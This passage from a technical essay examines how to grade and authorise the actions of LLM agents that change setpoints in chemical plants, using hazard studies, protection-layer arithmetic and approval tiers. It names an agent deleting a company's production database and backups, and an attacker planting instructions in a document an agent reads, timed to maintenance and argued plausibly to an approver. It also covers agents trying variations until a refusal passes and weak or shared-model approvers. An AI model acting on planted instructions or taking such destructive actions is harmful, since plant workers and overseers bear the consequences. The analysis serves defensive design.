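An obvious and good objection is that this method overrates every action. If the coolant valve stays at its normal opening, even one per cent more feed will eventually cause a runaway, because the rising temperature speeds up the reaction. The reactor reaches the alarm threshold after nearly two hours. The method therefore gives a one per cent increase the same level as doubling the feed, and it would give a warm afternoon that level too. If a plant required a senior engineer's signature for every action rated severe, its staff would soon switch the agent off or sign without checking.

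One experiment gives the worry some support. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026), a language model set targets for a simulated distillation column every five minutes, and a rule-based check tested each proposal on a copy of the simulation against nine fixed constraints. The check intervened 590 times, 534 of them because the column's operating specification was exactly at a safety limit. It therefore interfered with well-behaved operation as well as containing bad proposals. The experiment concerns where to set hard limits rather than how to rate consequences, but it shows how much conservative engineering can disrupt operation when nobody adjusts it to the way the plant normally runs.

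The consequence level is not meant to settle the authorisation alone. The action type also counts, and a later calculation accounts for the safeguards and their probabilities of failure. A plant should not stop after assigning consequence levels, because a table of worst cases that ignores safeguards is a poor basis for permissions.

### Commands that come late or not at all

A HAZOP starts from the plant's pipes and vessels, while System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from whoever gives the commands. STPA assumes that accidents can come from unsafe interactions between components even when none has failed, as *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) explains.

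The analysis has four steps. First, the team defines the losses it wants to avoid and the hazards that lead to them. Second, it draws a diagram of the controllers (people, conventional programs or agents), the commands they give and the feedback they receive. Third, it works out how each command could be unsafe. Fourth, it looks for the circumstances that could lead to an unsafe command.

The third step is the most useful one for classifying actions. A command can be unsafe in four ways: the controller does not give it when it should, gives it when it should not, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keeps it going for the wrong length of time. For the command to start the reactor's standby coolant pump, the four look like this:

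| How the command is unsafe | On the reactor |
|---|---|
| Not given | The main pump has stopped, and the agent does not start the spare |
| Given | The agent starts the spare while a fitter has its casing open |
| Wrong time or order | The agent starts the spare after the reactor has passed 110 °C, or before it opens the valve that supplies the pump |
| Wrong duration | Both pumps run for hours, the reactor cools and raw material builds up |

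A list of writable values would miss the first row. This row gives the start command a deadline, about 20 minutes here, as well as a consequence level. A HAZOP team could find the same problem under "no flow" in the coolant circuit, but would probably record the cause as a failed pump rather than a controller that did nothing.

Like the derivation from the HAZOP, this step ignores existing protections. Mylius (2025) applies the method to an AI company's internal coding agent in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, and explains that at this point the analysis records only the ways a command could be unsafe in the worst environment, without considering whether mitigations are in place.

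STPA also brings out conflicts between controllers. Suppose another program runs the site's cooling-water system and lets the supply warm from 20 °C to 30 °C to save electricity. This lowers the reactor's balance point only slightly, from 110 °C to about 108 °C. The agent then doubles the feed, which on its own would lower the balance point to about 98 °C. Together, the two changes lower it to about 95.4 °C, less than half a degree above the trip, even though both programs did what their owners wanted and no equipment broke. A HAZOP would probably list "warmer coolant" and "more feed" in separate rows, under different parts of the plant.

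STPA can take a lot of work. Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate that a small system with five components and 20 commands can produce 80 unsafe commands and 320 scenarios to examine. Mylius cites a more encouraging case, a pilot at Google in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The pilot examined the reliability of online services, so it is weak evidence of how long STPA would take for a chemical plant. For an agent on the example reactor, it seems reasonable to do the HAZOP-based derivation for every writable value and to save STPA for commands that the plant depends on, such as the pump start, and for quantities that more than one controller can affect.

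### Limits with a response attached

Refineries already use a scheme that ties a graded risk to a required response. The American Petroleum Institute's Recommended Practice 584 (API, 2021) covers integrity operating windows, which are limits on process variables. Staying outside these limits for a given time can affect the soundness of equipment. The main concern is damage such as corrosion, which eats away at pipes and vessels until one leaks.

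The practice has three tiers. Inspectioneering's *Integration of Integrity Operating Windows into Process Safety Management* (2020) gives their typical time scales, and an article in the magazine of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, AIChE (2020), supplies the refinery examples:

| Limit | Example | Speed of damage beyond the limit | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Acidic water at the top of a crude oil distillation tower | Hours to days | Operators act at once, often on an alarm |
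| Standard | More sulphur in the feed where the metal is above 260 °C | Weeks to months | Staff plan a correction |
| Informational | Nitrogen in the feed, which can lead to salt deposits and pitting | Long term | Specialists follow the trend |

*Implementing Integrity Operating Window Program*, published in Chemical Engineering, states that a critical limit explicitly requires immediate operator action. The response to a standard limit is more flexible. Informational limits mostly concern variables that operators may be unable to control directly (Gysbers, 2017, *Using Rolling Averages for IOW “Informational” Monitoring*), so they are meant for the process engineer or the corrosion specialist.

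For the acidic tower, AIChE suggests that the operator check that the neutralising chemical's pump is working, then add more of the chemical or more wash water. The operator records what was done, and staff use these records to revise the programme. A plant that already works this way will find it natural to involve different people depending on which limit is crossed.

But the tiers can't simply replace consequence levels. They mostly rank speed, and a pipe that corrodes over six months can leak as badly as one that corrodes over a weekend. They also cover what people do after the plant has crossed a limit, whereas authorisation has to come before an action.

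The idea of recording how much time there is to respond does carry over. Increasing the reactor's feed by 1 per cent has the same worst outcome as increasing it by 100 per cent, but with the coolant valve stuck, the smaller increase takes nearly two hours to reach the alarm and the larger takes about nine minutes. A time column next to the consequence level would distinguish the two and address much of the complaint that the method overrates small changes.

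### Agents and hazard studies so far

Very little published work from 2025 and 2026 derives an agent's limits from a hazard study, and none of the leading experiments on industrial processes seems to have derived the agent's permissions from a plant's HAZOP.

In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz give a range for each of the eight control-loop setpoints that the agents may change. For example, the agents can set the reactor temperature between 325 and 340 K, and the trip activates at 348 K. Vyas and Mercangöz acknowledge that keeping a setpoint within its range does not guarantee that the plant will stay safe afterwards, and that they defined the plant's protective responses for the benchmark instead of taking them from a formal HAZOP. They also tested the control loops from the normal steady state, although the agents' job is to deal with faults. This is a reasonable shortcut for a simulated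 plant, but the ranges are not a suitable model for a real one.

The dry-room agent in *Narrow and Deep* works under the limits that the plant's software already applied to automated setpoint changes. An advantage is that the plant's engineers chose these limits for real equipment, but whether they suit an agent depends on why the engineers chose them. A limit that protects a chiller from wear may be far too loose, or needlessly tight, for another hazard.

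Misra and colleagues come closer. Their software checks each proposed action against a plant profile that includes a graph of the plant's safety case, the argued justification that the plant is safe. An action that fails a check on evidence, hazard understanding, authority or physical consequences is ineligible, however useful it might be. But people have to write the profile, and Misra and colleagues warn that incomplete procedures or wrong constraints in it can produce misleading verdicts. The two profiles released so far cover a cooled reactor and a distillation column. The framework applies after somebody has done the derivation, and they state in their limitations section that it does not replace a HAZOP.

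*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a complete derivation, though for office software. It applies STPA to an agent that resolves calendar clashes and emails the people affected. One hazard is that an email to colleagues reveals a private medical appointment. The paper derives a requirement from this hazard, then a rule precise enough for software to enforce: an email must not contain event details that should be kept private from its recipient.

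Doshi and colleagues sort such rules into four groups: those that always block a sequence of actions, those that make it compulsory, those that leave it free, and those that require the user's confirmation. They then modelled the agent in Alloy, a tool that searches every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. Without the rules, Alloy quickly found ways for private data to leak, and with them it found none. The compulsory group is the most interesting for a plant because it deals with failures to act. On the reactor, such a rule might require the agent to start the spare coolant pump, or to call an operator, within two minutes of the main pump stopping. Doshi and colleagues also accept that in safety-critical settings the right answer may be very limited autonomy or no agent at all.

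Agents may also end up writing the hazard studies. In *ChemE-as-Code* (2026), an open-source project for using agents in chemical engineering, an agent drafted a HAZOP of an ammonia plant with 16 parts, 67 deviations, 72 scenarios and 59 safeguards. Of its 104 initial risk ratings, 59 were high or very high. No human team has met to review the study, and every entry still has the status "proposed". Raeisdanaei and colleagues report that in some earlier evaluations of language models on STPA, half of the output or less was correct. Those evaluations used much older models, so they may well understate what current ones can do. Still, if an agent's permissions depend on a study it drafted, the agent has influenced its own permissions, and people need to review the draft with that in mind.

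### What the studies leave out

HAZOP teams usually consider one initial failure at a time, which keeps the work manageable and suits equipment whose parts fail independently. An agent with write access to ten setpoints can get several of them wrong in the same minute for a single reason, such as confusing two reactors. Koelemij warns about sequences of actions that are acceptable in isolation but unsafe in combination, and a study with one cause per row will not reveal many of these. Checking every combination is impractical, since ten setpoints make 45 pairs even without considering how far each one moves. The team can more practically examine groups of setpoints that affect the same balance, such as the reactor's heat balance.

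The studies also assume, often implicitly, that operators are human. A team may have dismissed a deviation as not credible because nobody would change a setpoint forty times in an hour, but an agent might. The team may also have listed "operator notices and corrects" as a safeguard, which is lost if the agent has taken over the operator's job. Deliberate attacks are another gap. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, chose not to use HAZOP for their own analysis of AI agents, partly because it assumes well-defined parts with a clear design intent rather than an adversary. They also note that different analysts using STPA would plausibly identify different sets of hazards. Two competent teams could therefore put the same action in different classes, so it helps to record the reason for each classification next to it.

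A hazard study can also be out of date. The US rule requires a team to update and revalidate each hazard analysis at least every five years. The handbook *Guidelines for Revalidating a Process Hazard Analysis* has sections on logic errors and undocumented hazards in earlier studies, so a team shouldn't assume that the previous study was right. Primatech's *Regulatory Requirements and Expectations for PHA Revalidation* lists what a revalidation should include, such as reviewing incident reports and checking that the plant's process safety information is complete and up to date. It also encourages a check in the field.

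In five years, a plant could replace an agent's underlying model several times, and a single tool update can add a writable value overnight. The US rule also requires a formal review before changes to a plant's technology or procedures, and connecting an agent that writes setpoints seems to be such a change. It is therefore sensible to repeat the derivation whenever there is a change to the values the agent can write or the equipment those values control, regardless of when the next revalidation is due.

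## Calculating how much authorisation an action needs

A consequence level shows how bad an action's worst outcome could be, but not how often to expect it. Process engineers estimate that frequency with layer of protection analysis (LOPA). They take the number of times a year that something goes wrong, multiply it by the chance that each safeguard then fails, and compare the result with the highest accident frequency the company will tolerate. If the result is too high, the gap shows how much more protection the plant needs. Authorisation can provide some of that protection by stopping bad actions before they reach the equipment.

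### Multiplying the safeguards

The formula is short:

f = f₀ × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here f is the accident frequency per year, and f₀ is the frequency of the initiating event, the first failure in the sequence. Each p is one safeguard's probability of failure on demand, the chance that it doesn't work when needed. Suppose the example reactor's coolant pump stops once in ten years, and the trip and the relief valve each fail one time in 100. The vessel then bursts 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 times a year, or once every 100,000 years on average.

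Several chemical companies independently developed versions of the method. Their engineers compared them at a 1997 conference, and AIChE's Center for Chemical Process Safety published the first book on the method in 2001.

Simple multiplication works only if the safeguards are independent of each other and of the initiating event, as *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) notes. British regulators and fuel companies set two more conditions in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, their guidance after a petrol tank overflowed and exploded at Buncefield in 2005. A safeguard must be auditable, and it must prevent the accident on its own by detecting the problem, deciding what to do and doing it in time. An alarm therefore counts as a safeguard only together with an operator who knows how to respond and a valve that works.

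The target frequency comes from outside the calculation. The British guidance treats an accident that kills one person as broadly acceptable below 1 in 100,000 a year. For two to ten deaths, the threshold is 1 in a million a year. Above the threshold, the company must keep reducing the risk wherever reasonably practicable. The example plant uses a target of 1 in 100,000 a year for a burst reactor.

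Analysts usually start from published failure probabilities:

| Safeguard | Chance of failure when needed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary control system | 1 in 10 | AIChE |
| Operator's response to an ordinary alarm | 1 in 10 at best | Fuel storage guidance |
| Relief valve | 1 in 100 | AIChE |

These are screening values, and the published range for relief valves runs from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000. *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) argues that many companies copy such numbers without checking that their own equipment achieves them. Bridges and Dowell were also principal authors of the 2001 book. Relief valves often have isolation valves beside them for maintenance, and several companies found that staff had left one closed in 1 to 4 per cent of cases, even with a tag marking it as open. The paper therefore puts a relief valve with an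 isolation valve at 1 in 10 until the site proves otherwise.

### Safety integrity levels

The failure probability of a trip depends on how engineers build and test it. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industry, grades these systems by safety integrity level, or SIL. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *How to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs) classified as high-demand mode*, set out the ranges:

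| Level | Chance of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |

The middle column suits a trip that rarely has to act, and the last column suits one that acts often or continuously. A trip that fails one time in 100 is at the more reliable end of SIL 1.

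A trip rated at a high level may not achieve it. According to Bridges and colleagues, the standard calculation counts only instrument failures. It leaves out the chance that a technician forgets to take the trip out of bypass or miscalibrates several sensors in the same way. With those errors included, a trip calculated to be SIL 3 may perform like SIL 1.

### Counting the agent among the causes

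An agent that changes setpoints counts as a cause, as in the hazard study, so its errors belong at the start of the formula. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026), about agents that run laboratory instruments, recommends treating such an agent as a fallible operator rather than a safety controller.

In the fuel storage guidance, the frequency of a human error is the number of times a year somebody does the task multiplied by the chance of the error each time. A weekly task with an error probability of 0.01 gives 52 × 0.01 = 0.52 errors a year. The same formula can be used for an agent's errors, with its number of actions a year in place of the 52.

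The same guidance also counts everything that keeps a process under normal control, including the people, as part of the basic control system, so an agent that sets the feed is arguably part of it too. Under IEC 61511, nobody may claim that such a system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years) unless they build and run it to the standard for safety systems. An agent's good record would not change that. With the trip and the relief valve as backup, an agent at this limit would cause about 9 accidents in a million years, which is nearly all that the example plant's target allows. It seems sensible to use the operator formula but never to claim a rate of dangerous errors below this limit.

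An agent treated as a cause also gets no credit as a safeguard against its own mistakes. The guidance's simplest approach assumes that someone whose error started the problem will not respond correctly to the alarm that follows. By the same logic, it may be useful for an agent to watch the reactor for the effects of its own feed changes, but the calculation does not count this as a safeguard.

### A worked example

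The figures here are illustrative. The agent makes 2,000 feed changes a year. One in 1,000 would burst the vessel if no safeguard responded, which makes two dangerous changes a year. The trip and the relief valve each fail one time in 100. The plant can add a hard limit (a maximum feed setpoint that the agent cannot change) and approval by a person who checks each change independently. Each of these misses one dangerous change in 10.

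| Protection | Calculation | Accidents per year | Against the target of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip and relief valve | 2 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 2 in 10,000 | 20 times too high |
| The same, with a hard limit | × 0.1 | 2 in 100,000 | 2 times too high |
| The same, with a hard limit and an independent approval | × 0.1 | 2 in 1,000,000 | 5 times lower |

The value for the hard limit is the usual one for an ordinary control system. It has to account for more than software faults, because a change within the limit can still be dangerous, for example if deposits have reduced the cooling capacity. The value for the approval is an assumption, and how reliably people catch bad proposals in practice is a separate question.

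The high alarm gets no credit, partly because the operator would have too little time to respond. If the agent set six times the normal feed, the reactor would go from the alarm to the trip in under two minutes, even with the coolant valve fully open. Bridges and colleagues also allow each work group to count only once in a scenario, so if the control-room operator approves the agent's changes, the plant can't also count that operator's response to the alarm.

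The example also assumes that the trip can stop a runaway at any feed the agent might set. A trip that acts too late should get no credit, however reliable its parts are.

To meet the target, the controls in front of the trip must together let through no more than 1 dangerous change in 20. The plant could instead install a more reliable trip, but it would have to fail no more than one time in 2,000, which is SIL 3. The plant could also cut the agent to 100 feed changes a year. For most plants, a limit and an approval will probably be cheaper than either.

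### Four ways to lose the margin

If the agent makes 20,000 changes a year instead of 2,000, the final figure rises to 2 in 100,000, twice the target. Each change is no more dangerous than before, but an authorisation that is adequate at one rate of change may be inadequate at a higher rate.

The approval can also add no protection. Suppose the agent misreads the strength of the raw material, asks for twice the feed and writes a clear explanation based on the wrong strength. An approver who sees only that explanation cannot notice the error. According to the fuel storage guidance, a human checker who uses the same information as the person being checked can be expected to repeat the mistake. The approval's failure probability is then close to 1, and the result goes back to 2 in 100,000.

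Most real approvers fall somewhere in between. If a share c of the dangerous proposals come from information that the approver also relies on, the approver misses c + (1 − c) × 0.1 of them, which meets the target as long as c is below about 44 per cent. *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016) explains that the British regulator refuses credit for an operator who relies on the control system's own sensor and display, or who has other demands on their time. Few control-room operators would meet these conditions as approvers.

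Using a second language model as the approver raises the same problem. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives the example of a caregiving robot whose three safety layers fail 5, 10 and 8 per cent of the time. If the layers were independent, any two would fail together in 0.4 to 0.8 per cent of cases. The paper assumes 2 per cent because the layers share a language model. These figures are illustrative too, but it is hard to dispute that sharing a model makes joint failures more likely.

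Third, the margin is lost if the relief valve has isolation valves that nobody audits. The relief valve's failure probability then becomes 1 in 10, and the result is again 2 in 100,000.

The fourth is a shared cause that disables the trip and the relief valve together, such as a crew that maintains both badly. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the protection of the Large Hadron Collider, shows that even an unlikely shared cause can account for most of the total. In this example, both safeguards would fail by coincidence one time in 10,000. If a shared cause also disables both one time in 1,000, the chance that both fail is about 11 in 10,000 and the accident frequency is 2.2 in 100,000.

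The example is also lenient because it allots the whole target to the agent. In the fuel storage guidance, the target applies to the combined accident frequency from all causes, and the coolant pump in the first calculation alone accounts for 1 in 100,000. A plant should therefore allot only part of the target to the agent.

Bridges and colleagues describe analysts who add extra factors, such as the chance that nobody is nearby, to lower the result until it meets the target. One such factor is the fraction of the year when the hazard exists. For an agent that changes the feed only while the reactor is running, this factor would count the running time twice, because the 2,000 changes already occur only in those hours.

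### When the trip has to act too often

The multiplication also relies on the trip rarely having to act. Under IEC 61511, a safety function is in low-demand operation if it has to act no more than once a year, and in high-demand operation if it has to act more often. In a third mode, continuous operation, the function keeps the process safe as part of its normal running. For low demand, the older definition in IEC's *mode of operation (SIL)* also requires that demands come no more than twice as often as proof tests, which are periodic checks that the trip still works.

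Proof tests matter because a trip can break without anyone noticing. If it breaks at a random moment, it stays broken for half a test interval on average, so its average probability of failure on demand is roughly its failure rate multiplied by half that interval. This is a good guide as long as a test usually finds the fault before the plant needs the trip, which is not the case when demands come more often than tests.

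Here is how often the agent in the example would call on the trip each year:

| Feed changes a year | No control in front of the trip | Hard limit | Hard limit and independent approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 2 | 0.2 |

Without a control in front of the trip, even the slower agent calls on the trip often enough to put it into high-demand operation. The faster agent does so even with the hard limit in place. Plant staff may not notice, because they have not changed the trip itself.

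When a trip crosses this boundary, the plant may need a second sensor or valve, because IEC 61511 requires a SIL 2 function in high-demand operation to keep working after one device fails. The required reliability can also rise, as Lundteigen and colleagues calculate for a system that releases gas to a flare, with a mechanical backup behind the trip. At two demands a year, the trip is allowed to fail one time in 200 and needs about four tests a year. At 20 demands a year, it is allowed to fail only one time in 2,000, which is SIL 3, and would need about 36 tests a year. Testing that often adds wear and disrupts operation.

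On the other hand, simple multiplication overstates the risk in high-demand operation. Bridges and colleagues advise replacing the frequency of the initiating event with the failure rate of the trip, because an accident can happen only after the trip has broken. With yearly tests and a failure probability of 0.01, the example trip breaks 0.02 times a year. With the relief valve as backup, that gives 2 accidents in 10,000 years, whether the agent calls on the trip twice a year or 20 times.

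This ceiling limits the likelihood of a burst vessel even if the agent's error rate is far higher than anyone thought. But it is still 20 times the target. It also holds only if staff repair the trip whenever a demand shows that it has failed, and if the agent cannot alter the trip or the relief valve.

### Doubtful inputs

The least reliable number in the example is the agent's error rate of 1 in 1,000. The formula assumes that every feed change has the same, independent chance of error, but a language-model agent carries its mistakes forward. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to trace errors through 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The typical error entered about a fifth of the way through a run. In 72 per cent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88 per cent of those cases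 no agent acted on it. The study covers only failed runs, so it shows how errors persist but not how common they are.

On the reactor, an agent that has confused two units of flow will probably confuse them in the next twenty changes. This clustering doesn't necessarily cause more accidents, since a trip that works the first time is likely to work the second, but it makes the error rate hard to measure. If the agent's dangerous changes come in bursts of 20 once every ten years, they average two a year, but about nine in ten year-long trials would include none.

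In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how consistently 15 models perform across repeated runs and how well they cope with rephrased instructions and failing tools. They found that two years of releases had improved reliability much less than accuracy, though newer models may be steadier. If an agent makes more mistakes when its tools or data fail, its errors will cluster during plant upsets, when some safeguards may already be out of action. The formula does not account for this because it assumes that agent errors and safeguard failures are unrelated.

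Averages are also unreliable if somebody is trying to cause an accident. If the trip is out of service for testing and repair for 88 hours a year, that alone gives it an average failure probability of 1 in 100. An attacker who knows the maintenance schedule and can influence the agent, perhaps by planting instructions in a document it reads, will choose those hours, when the trip's failure probability is 1. The attacker can also pick a feed just inside the hard limit and give the approver a plausible reason for it, leaving little except the relief valve to prevent an accident. In *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026) start from an attacker instead and include how reachable and exploitable each path is. They also warn against multiplying the benefits of overlapping controls. Their scores are meant only for comparison, so they can't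 be checked against a target such as 1 in 100,000.

A short trial can't establish the rate of dangerous changes either. If n independent trials produce no dangerous change, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. At 2,000 changes a year, a four-week trial covers about 150 changes. Even if none were dangerous, the true rate could be 1 in 50, or 40 dangerous changes a year instead of two.

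The hardware figures are uncertain too. Bridges and colleagues put the uncertainty of a typical input at a factor of ten either way, and doubt that the errors cancel out, because the same management looks after all the equipment. Licensing studies for nuclear power stations put the chance of a core meltdown at 1 in a million per reactor-year, but Bridges and colleagues counted eight meltdowns in about 9,000 reactor-years, or roughly 1 in 1,000. They say three of the eight were never made public, but the other five alone would still make the prediction several hundred times too low.

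They conclude that a calculated frequency below 1 in 10,000 a year is meaningless. This casts doubt on the worked example, whose target is ten times lower, and on the British guidance, whose table goes down to 1 in 100 million. It also means that the method is far too imprecise to support a result like "2 times too high".

### Comparisons and a testable error rate

Bridges and colleagues still recommend LOPA, but for comparing options rather than for its absolute results. This suits authorisation because the agent's error rate multiplies the result for every option for the same action equally, so it cancels out of the comparison. Whether the rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100, an approver with a separate flow reading gives more protection than one who reads the agent's explanation, and a hard limit gives less if the agent's account can edit it. A plant can also count and cap the number of actions,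 which it can't do with the error rate.

The calculation can also run backwards, from the target to the worst agent that the plant could tolerate. The last column of this table uses the 3/n rule:

| Controls in front of the trip | Highest tolerable rate of dangerous changes | Trial needed, with no dangerous change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 changes, or 30 years |
| Hard limit | 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 changes, or 3 years |
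| Hard limit and independent approval | 1 in 200 | 600 changes, or under 4 months |

With both the limit and the approver in place, staff can check the claim about the agent in a few months, as long as they judge every change it proposes, including blocked ones. With neither control, no practical trial at that pace could support the claim. The trial should include start-ups and faults as well as steady running. If the underlying model is replaced, the count starts again.

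LOPA is too much work to apply to every action an agent can take. Some of its originators expected engineers to use it on only 1 to 5 per cent of the scenarios in a hazard study. For an agent, it is best suited to actions with severe or catastrophic consequences and actions the agent repeats thousands of times a year.

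## Forms of authorisation and the actions each suits

A risk calculation can show that a plant needs a control that stops nine dangerous changes in ten, but not who should operate it or what they should look at. An authorisation has to specify who decides, when, on what information and for how long the decision holds. The six tiers here differ on those points.

| Tier | Who decides | When | How long it holds | Information |
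|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing permission | Plant management | Once, before connecting the agent | Until the agent, its account or the equipment changes | Hazard study; list of what the account can do |
| Bounded permission | An engineer sets limits, and software checks each command against them | Limits in advance, check at every command | A fixed period, such as a shift | Hazard study; live plant readings |
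| Single approval | One named person | Just before the action | One action, for a few minutes | The exact command; readings that do not come from the agent |
| Dual approval | Two people, deciding separately | Just before the action | One action, for a few minutes | As for single approval, with a different source for each person |
| Change review | A team from several disciplines | Days or weeks before | Until an end date that the team sets | Technical reasons for the change; updated hazard study |
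| Closed to agents | Nobody can authorise the agent, though people can still make the change | Does not apply | Until the plant revises its rules | Does not apply |

In the example plant, the agent has standing permission to read temperatures. It might have bounded permission to change the feed by up to 5 per cent either way until the end of the shift, while software blocks any larger change.

Standing permission is the cheapest tier and the easiest to grant too widely. In May 2026 an agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for car businesses, ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted the company's production database along with its backups. The chief executive blamed a blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation, according to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*

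### Permits, overrides and change reviews

None of these tiers is new to industry. Single approval resembles the permit to work, a signed form that a plant issues before hazardous maintenance. The US process safety rule requires a permit for hot work, such as welding, on or near a covered process. The permit must identify the object to be worked on and the authorised dates, and confirm that fire precautions are in place.

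A permit protects people only if whoever acts next knows about it. On the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, the night crew restarted a pump without knowing that maintenance workers had removed its relief valve. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 people died. When an agent asks an operator to approve a pump start, the operator should therefore see every open permit on that pump next to the request.

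The industrial security standard IEC 62443-3-3 (2013) covers the software side. Its basic requirement is that a control system can enforce the permissions assigned to each human user. Enhancements for plants that face more capable attackers add further functions:

- The system enforces permissions on software and devices as well as people, which would include an agent with its own account.
- A supervisor can override a user's restrictions for a set time or sequence of events.
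- The system supports dual approval where an action could seriously affect the industrial process. The standard's example is a change to the setpoint of a critical process.

The standard requires dual approval only at the highest of its four security levels, so a plant that meets the third may not have it. The standard also lets the plant decide which actions count as serious. Supervisor override suits agents if the supervisor starts it and it ends automatically. For example, a supervisor could widen the agent's feed range for 30 minutes during an upset.

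US law already requires change review, under the name management of change. Before anyone alters a covered plant's chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, the employer must consider the technical basis, the effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, how long the change will last and who has to authorise it. The employer must also inform and train affected workers before start-up. The rule exempts replacements in kind, meaning parts that meet the original design specification, and people can apply that exemption too broadly.

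The duration of an authorisation matters because a limit that is safe under one set of conditions may be unsafe under another. Suppose a supplier delivers a weaker raw material for three weeks, and the plant compensates by raising the agent's maximum feed to 130 per cent of the normal rate. The reactor's heat output hardly changes. But if the higher limit is still in place when full-strength material returns, the agent can lower the balance point from 110 °C to about 105 °C without breaking any rule.

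### NE 178, step by step

Bounded permission needs software between the agent and the controls. NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation technology in the process industries, has published a recommendation for this, NE 178, "Verification of Request". It describes how outside applications can ask for changes, whereas an earlier recommendation, NE 175, let them read a plant's data but not write to it. NAMUR's *WG 2.8 Automation Architectures* dates NE 178 to March 2025.

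A request passes through five steps, in the order given by the trade-fair site Valve World Expo. The details come from Pakala and Diedrich, in *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept*, who worked from an account of the draft. Here the agent asks for 5 per cent more feed:

1. **Authentication and authorisation.** A server checks the agent's identity and whether it may send requests at all. If the identity check fails, the server does not reply.
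2. **Verification.** The server tests the request against rules that the plant's owner wrote, probably as yes-or-no expressions. One might be "the new feed is no more than 105 per cent of normal".
3. **Mapping.** The agent has asked for a result in general terms and need not know how the plant is wired. Software translates the request into a specific variable in the control system, here the feed setpoint.
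4. **Acceptance.** Software checks whether the plant is in a fit state for the change. It might refuse because the staff who need to monitor the change are away.
5. **Mapping verification.** Software checks that the translated change is still needed and possible. If a request involves several changes and one of them is impossible, the software rejects the whole request.

The change reaches the controls only after that. A second server, closer to the plant, handles the later steps and never communicates directly with the requester. Both servers log every request and reply, along with the time of each.

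The requester learns how far its request got, but nothing about the plant's internals. This protects the owner's know-how and gives an attacker less information. However, an honest agent may not learn why the plant refused, and may try slight variations until one passes. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for agents' access to software tools, instead attaches a fixed reason code to each refusal. A code such as "above feed limit" seems a fair compromise for a plant, as long as it does not state the limit.

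Pakala and Diedrich tried the scheme on a model water tank with an inlet valve and an outlet valve. The requester can ask only to open or close the inlet. Its message includes a description, a priority and an estimate of the request's impact, which in the example is medium for closing the inlet. The impact estimate may be useful in a log, but a plant should not use it to choose the tier, because the requester would then be rating its own action.

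NE 178 is close to a complete design for bounded permission, but it does not include approval tiers, and it calls for plants to automate the acceptance step, without human involvement where possible. *OpenPort Protocol* describes a way to combine bounded permission with approval. An authorised write request becomes a draft for a person to review, unless someone has switched on automatic execution for a limited time. When that time runs out, the agent automatically returns from bounded permission to single approval.

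### The trouble with "human in the loop"

Most discussions of AI oversight use a shorter vocabulary. The OECD (2021), an intergovernmental economic organisation, grades AI systems by "action autonomy", and Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, give definitions of its four levels:

| OECD level | Meaning | Nearest equivalent here |
|---|---|---|
| Human support | The system recommends, and a person decides whether to act | Advice |
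| Human in the loop | The system proposes an action and waits for approval | Single approval, dual approval or change review |
| Human on the loop | The system acts unless a person stops it | Bounded permission, if somebody is watching |
| Human out of the loop | The system acts without human involvement | Standing or bounded permission |

The term "human in the loop" applies to both an operator's ten-second click and a team's two-week review, so it doesn't indicate whether an authorisation is strong enough. It also leaves out actions that nobody may authorise an agent to take.

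The labels also usually describe a whole system. The OECD (2022) gives a credit-scoring system a single rating, "Medium (human on-the-loop)". That may suit software with one kind of output, but the reactor agent might read a sensor, recommend cleaning, move a setpoint and ask to start a pump within an hour. Rating it by its riskiest action would make its ordinary work impractical, while rating it by its most common action would leave pump starts with too little oversight.

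"On the loop" also assumes the person can react in time. Someone supervising forty other control loops may well miss a doubled feed in the few minutes between the alarm and the trip.

The word "approver" does not have a consistent meaning. In a scale by Feng and colleagues that Lassiter and Bent reproduce, the agent needs the approver only when it meets an obstacle it cannot get past, whereas under single approval the approver decides on every action.

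### A tier for each class

The table below combines these practices with the consequence levels from the hazard study. No regulator or standards body has issued it, and a plant should treat it as a starting point.

| Action type | Negligible | Minor | Serious | Severe | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Standing | Standing | Standing | Bounded | Bounded |
| Advise | Standing | Standing | Standing | Single | Dual |
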